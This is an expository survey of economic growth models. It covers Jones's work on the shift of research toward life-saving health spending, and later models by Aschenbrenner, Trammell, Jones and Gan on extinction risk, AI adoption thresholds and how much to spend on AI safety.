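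Patents measure the results of research rather than spending on it. Medical equipment and pharmaceuticals accounted for about 4 percent of US patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. The trend is similar for American and foreign inventors. Most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so a count of them is only a rough guide to the number of useful ideas.

Health spending has moved in the same direction. All 16 rich countries with data for both 1971 and 2010 spent a larger share of GDP on health in 2010. In the United States the share rose from 5 percent in 1960 to over 17 percent by 2013, according to Jones's summary in the NBER Reporter (2013). Hall and Jones had projected that the optimal share of GDP to spend on health would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of the century. If the US share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year,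 it would reach about 25 percent in 2050, or about 40 percent if it kept rising at the same percentage rate. The projection is therefore in line with past trends, although it is for optimal rather than actual spending.

Jones also reports that US health spending per person grew by 4.67 percent a year between 1950 and 2009, and other consumption by 1.84 percent, when both are adjusted with the same overall price index. With the official price index for each sector, the rates are 3.10 and 2.05 percent. Jones prefers the first pair because official statistics miss much of the improvement in medical care. For example, the official statistics imply that productivity in health care has been falling, but one detailed study found that the real price of treating heart attacks, adjusted for the quality of the treatment, fell by 1.1 percent a year between 1983 and 1994.

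If the economy were already on its long-run path, the drag factor would equal the slower rate divided by the faster one. That ratio is about 0.4 using the preferred figures and about 0.66 using the official ones. Jones treated the lower number as only suggestive, because most researchers still work outside health and the economy is far from its long-run path.

### Other reasons for the rise of health

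Health spending includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements, which save few lives, and excludes safer highways and fences around swimming pools, which save lives. A rising health share could therefore overstate or understate the shift that the model predicts.

Health spending can also rise for reasons unrelated to γ. In a 2004 working paper, Jones modeled an economy in which new treatments make more diseases curable at a price and a program like Medicare pays the bills of the elderly. That model also reproduces the American rise in health spending. In a 2006 paper, Jones, Alan Garber and Paul Romer argued that health insurance subsidizes demand so heavily that drug companies may have too much incentive to innovate. Generous insurance could therefore move research into medicine even if people did not value survival more as they got richer.

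Aging is another possible explanation for the shift, because an older population would increase the demand for drugs for older patients at any level of income. According to the working paper *Private and Social Returns to R&D*, pharmaceutical companies do a significant share of American research, and much of their research is on such drugs.

Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2009) tried to isolate the effect of income by using changes in oil prices, which made some counties in the southern United States richer or poorer for reasons unrelated to health. They found that a 10 percent rise in income increased hospital spending by only 7 percent, too little for a luxury good. Jones replied that these income changes were temporary and local. People may save most of a temporary gain, and a rise in one county's income does not change which insurance plans are available. His reply is reasonable,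 but it also means that local data of this kind can't confirm his theory.

Even a perfect measurement of the past shift would not settle the long-run direction of research. With log utility and β = 0.25, research eventually moves toward consumption, but v rises faster than the death rate falls until v reaches about 4. Jones and several coauthors later estimated that v has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. Decades of movement toward life-saving research would therefore be compatible with a later reversal.

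Jones presented these trends to show that the case with slower consumption growth might be relevant in practice, not to test his model. The model describes the best possible allocation, and he saw ample reason to doubt that the American health system achieves it. The composition data support the claim that the slower-growth case might be relevant, but they are little help in estimating how large the slowdown would be.

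### How large the drag might be

Jones estimated the size of the shift by computing the drag factor for several plausible combinations of parameters. Here k is the ratio of the feasible growth rate to population growth.

| k | β = 0.25, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.25, γ = 2 | β = 0.10, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.10, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

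The factors range from 0.33 to 0.79 and average 0.56, so in the average case consumption would grow at 56 percent of its feasible rate. That average depends on which values Jones put in the table, where γ is always at least 1.5. Costa and Kahn's elasticities, with v = 6, β = 0.25 and k = 1, imply a smaller slowdown, with factors of about 0.73 to 0.90. If v was lower than 6 in the decades they studied, the implied γ is lower too, and consumption might grow at its full feasible rate.

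These are long-run results, so Jones also simulated the path toward them. He looked for parameters that produce a year resembling the present-day United States, with v = 3.5, GDP per person growing at 2 percent and a quarter of scientists working to save lives. The best fit, with γ = 2.70 and β = 0.60, came close to these targets, with GDP growth of 1.9 percent and 21 percent of scientists in the life-saving sector.

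In that year consumption grows at 1.6 percent and life-saving goods at 2.2 percent. The growth of life-saving goods comes mostly from workers moving into the sector, because at first technology there improves more slowly than in the consumption sector. In the long run, life-saving goods and GDP both grow at the feasible rate of 3.2 percent. Jones reports that consumption growth settles at 1.3 percent, but his formula and parameters give about 1.4 percent.

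In this simulation, GDP growth rises from 1.9 to 3.2 percent, but almost all of the extra growth goes into saving lives. As a result, consumption growth does not rise with GDP growth, though it hardly falls from its present rate.

Jones called the exercise an illustration, and its parameters are a good reason to treat it as one. The β of 0.60 is at least twice the direct estimates, and the implied k of 3.2 is well above the range of 0.5 to 2 that he considered plausible for his table. Changing β alone to 0.25 would cut long-run consumption growth to about 0.8 percent a year. Jones also found parameters that more easily matched the share of scientists in life-saving research, but with them he had difficulty getting 2 percent GDP growth in the same year.

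## Later models of extinction risk and AI

In Jones's two-sector model, some people die each year and the rest carry on. After human extinction nobody is left to carry on, so humanity's long-run survival depends on the hazard rate, the annual chance of such a catastrophe, in every future year. If q is the hazard rate, the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is

e^(−total risk), where total risk is the sum of q over all future time

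With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent but falls by 1 percent a year, the hazards for all future years add up to 0.1, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 90 percent. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough for this sum to stay finite.

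### Extinction in the two-sector model

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this kind of risk into Jones's two-sector model. (The draft became an Oxford working paper in 2020.) He made two changes. Consumption now creates danger, because it brings more emissions, more hazardous biotechnology or more powerful AI. And the danger depends on the economy's total output, not output per person, since a climate catastrophe depends on total emissions. The hazard rate is

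q = constant × C^a × H^(−b)

where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and a and b measure how strongly each affects the hazard.

If a is below b, the hazard falls as the economy grows, even if safety's share of workers and scientists never changes. If a is above b, fixed shares make catastrophe certain, so society has to keep moving workers and scientists into safety work. Doing so is optimal for any γ, whereas Jones's original model required γ above 1 + β. But the optimal shift is fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1.

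If a is greater than (1+k)b, where k is again the ratio of the feasible growth rate to population growth, the hazard keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety. With k = 1, this happens when consumption is more than twice as potent in creating danger as safety spending is in removing it. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible", but he had little evidence on a or b. He inferred that a is probably above b because danger seems to have grown over the past century even though safety's share of spending has probably grown too, and he could not find good data on that share.

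### Why standing still can be unsafe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, started over with a simpler model, in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it reduces total risk if that risk is finite. If total risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration doesn't change it.

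Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because a world that stays at today's technology keeps today's hazard forever, and any constant hazard eventually produces a catastrophe. Returning to an earlier level of technology doesn't help either. The hazard may have been much lower in 1924, but a world that went back there would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

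The argument assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rises in proportion to technology, but separate safety measures improve with time regardless of technology and divide the hazard by (1+t)² after t years. If technology stays at 1, the hazard adds up to 1 over all time, and humanity survives with probability 37 percent. If technology grows like the square root of 1+t, the probability is 14 percent. If it grows as fast as 1+t, catastrophe is certain. Slower technological progress can therefore be safer when safety work takes time that faster progress cannot shorten.

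### Why risk might rise and then fall

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain it by the rising value of life. They add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. While society is poor, consumption is worth too much to give up, so the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer and life becomes more valuable, the planner gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists find for pollution.

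Raising consumption by 1 percent adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard, q, by a fixed percentage, which reduces utility in proportion to q × W, where W is now the value of humanity's whole future. At the best level of consumption, this gain and loss are equal, so q × W must stay proportional to C^(1−γ).

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so W stops growing and q falls as fast as C^(1−γ). Because consumption grows exponentially, total risk is finite. With log utility (γ = 1), W grows steadily and q falls only like 1/t, which is too slow to keep total risk finite. If γ is below 1, W grows as fast as C^(1−γ) and the hazard settles at a positive constant. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1, even though the planner may care little about the distant future.

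This condition is easier to satisfy than Jones's, which requires γ to exceed 1 + β. With v = 6, the value of life must rise by more than about 1.17 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, compared with 1.42 percent under Jones's condition. But every study with an estimate below Jones's threshold also has an estimate below the lower one.

In the authors' illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of survival from today on is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, consumption grows only 0.8 percent a year, a drag factor of 0.4, while the hazard falls 0.4 percent a year. The authors chose some parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

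### Speeding up Russian roulette

Danger may also come from developing new technologies rather than from having them, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. Suppose the future holds 100 experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all of them is about 90 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Speeding them up only makes the danger come sooner. Stopping for good does reduce total risk, because the remaining experiments never happen.

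This neutrality depends on each experiment being equally dangerous at any speed. If running twice as many at once more than doubles the hazard, for instance because people take less care, faster progress raises total risk. A planner can offset some of this increase, because a measure that protects against all experiments, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, is more worthwhile when many are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this does not apply to safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately.

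The best speed then depends on how much of the danger already exists. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), which Aschenbrenner started, Trammell guessed that if the current hazard were 1 percent per century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. He thought most of the risk came from things like existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate.

In that split, experiments cause 20 percent of the hazard and existing dangers cause the rest. If doubling the speed of progress quadruples the hazard from experiments but halves the time spent crossing a given range of technology, then over that range the risk from experiments doubles and the risk from existing dangers halves. Total risk falls by a fifth. Quadrupling the speed returns total risk to its original level. If experiments instead cause 80 percent of the hazard, halving the speed cuts total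 risk by a fifth. Trammell noted that most of the risk the philosopher Toby Ord expects this century comes from technology that does not exist yet, so his own guess about today's hazard may be a poor guide to the risk from advanced AI.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a stronger claim than in the 2024 draft. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

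### A world without a single planner

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that Aschenbrenner's first version assumed a single planner making the best choice for the whole world, which he said "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, but real governments build them because they fear one another, and that fear does not necessarily fade as they get richer. A country may also rush to develop dangerous AI to avoid falling behind a rival, even if it has little need for the extra consumption.

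Even without hostility, countries have reasons to spend too little on safety. A May lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) lists two: much of the benefit goes to future generations, and protection against extinction is a global public good, so other countries benefit without paying.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting enough policy failure would reverse their result. They treat this as an exception, but it may apply to the real world. They themselves cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of what would be best even for people who care little about the distant future. Even when policy is bad, slower growth does not necessarily improve the odds of lasting survival. If technology only becomes more dangerous and policy never responds, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, and slower growth only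 postpones it. Slower growth does improve the odds if it gives safety measures or international agreements time to catch up, which is what many people who want slower AI development hope for.

### How long to use a dangerous AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. In the simple model of the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent for each year of use, with a chance q of killing everyone. It is best to keep using it until

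v(c) = g/q

For small risks this is the Russian roulette rule again, with g and q in place of ḡ and π.

If q is 1 percent a year, g/q is 10. Today v is about 6, so society should use the AI until v reaches 10. With log utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction by then. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1 reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction by then.

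The 33 percent figure is striking partly because expected utility rises only from 6 to 6.7, or about 12 percent. If q is 2 percent, g/q is 5, already below today's v, so it is best not to use the AI at all with either utility function. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up".

People with different incomes would also disagree. With γ = 2 and a 2 percent risk, only people who consume less than about 86 percent of the American average would want to start using the AI. Extinction would kill everyone, so the two groups cannot each have the risk they prefer.

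### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Adopting the AI kills everyone immediately with some probability, and otherwise raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent forever. He also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and one that cuts ordinary mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

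| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 shows why longer lives matter much more than extra consumption. Utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. People discount the future at 2 percent a year in total, half from impatience and half from the chance of dying. Even infinite consumption, which would bring utility to 7 in every future year, would make the future worth only 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth already yields a future worth 325, and 10 percent growth yields 341.7, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

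Halving mortality lowers the total discount rate to 1.5 percent and raises the ceiling from 350 to 467. The future with 10 percent growth is then worth 458, and 1 − 325/458 is 29 percent. In Jones's words, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra years of life give people more of all 6 or 7 units of utility, while extra consumption can only add to the last unit.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount rate, it falls from 7 to 3 percent if mortality stays the same, because more is at stake. If mortality halves, it rises to 91 percent. Most of that increase comes from assuming that the population grows faster forever once fewer people die, which is a fragile basis for accepting a 91 percent risk of extinction. In another example, where Jones keeps the number of births fixed and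 doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

Jones cautions that this model, like the Russian roulette model, treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and halved mortality, postponing the AI for a year reduces the value of the future by less than 1 percent. If the risk is small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.7 percentage points. So society could reasonably accept a 29 percent risk if it had to adopt the AI now or never, and still prefer to wait for a safer system if it could.

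### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that sum would be 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

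How much of the risk money can remove is the hard part. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending. This has the same form as the rule for dividing workers in the two-sector model.

Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction, realized after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. This totals nearly 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part, the optimal share falls to 7.2 percent. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or the initial risk is 0.1 percent, the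 optimal share is zero.

Because nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the part of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP with no weight on future generations, and 18.4 percent with a modest weight on them.

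The 65 percent figure reflects the ranges Jones chose, not the probability that such spending is justified. The range for risk is cautious, since the median AI researcher in a large survey put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. No comparable evidence supports the ranges for effectiveness. The case for large spending is therefore strong if spending reduces risk at roughly the assumed rate, but that rate is the least certain part of the calculation.

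### Who gives up what

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Gan studies the related question of whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from research that makes its systems more capable. Services to customers represent consumption in Gan's model, and the answer depends on how those services are valued.

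Gan assumes that lost services count the same at every date, which removes the wealth effect in Jones's models, but diminishing returns still matter in another way. The less computing power customers have left, the more the next unit is worth to them. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers requires a smaller sacrifice than taking it from capability research if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once the most dangerous period ends. If the regulator lets customers lose three times as much service, taking it from capability research always requires the smaller sacrifice.

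In Gan's model, slowing capability research increases danger by keeping the company at each risky level for longer, but reduces it by giving safety knowledge more time to build up. The baseline scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which early safety work paid for by customers lowers to 51 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.
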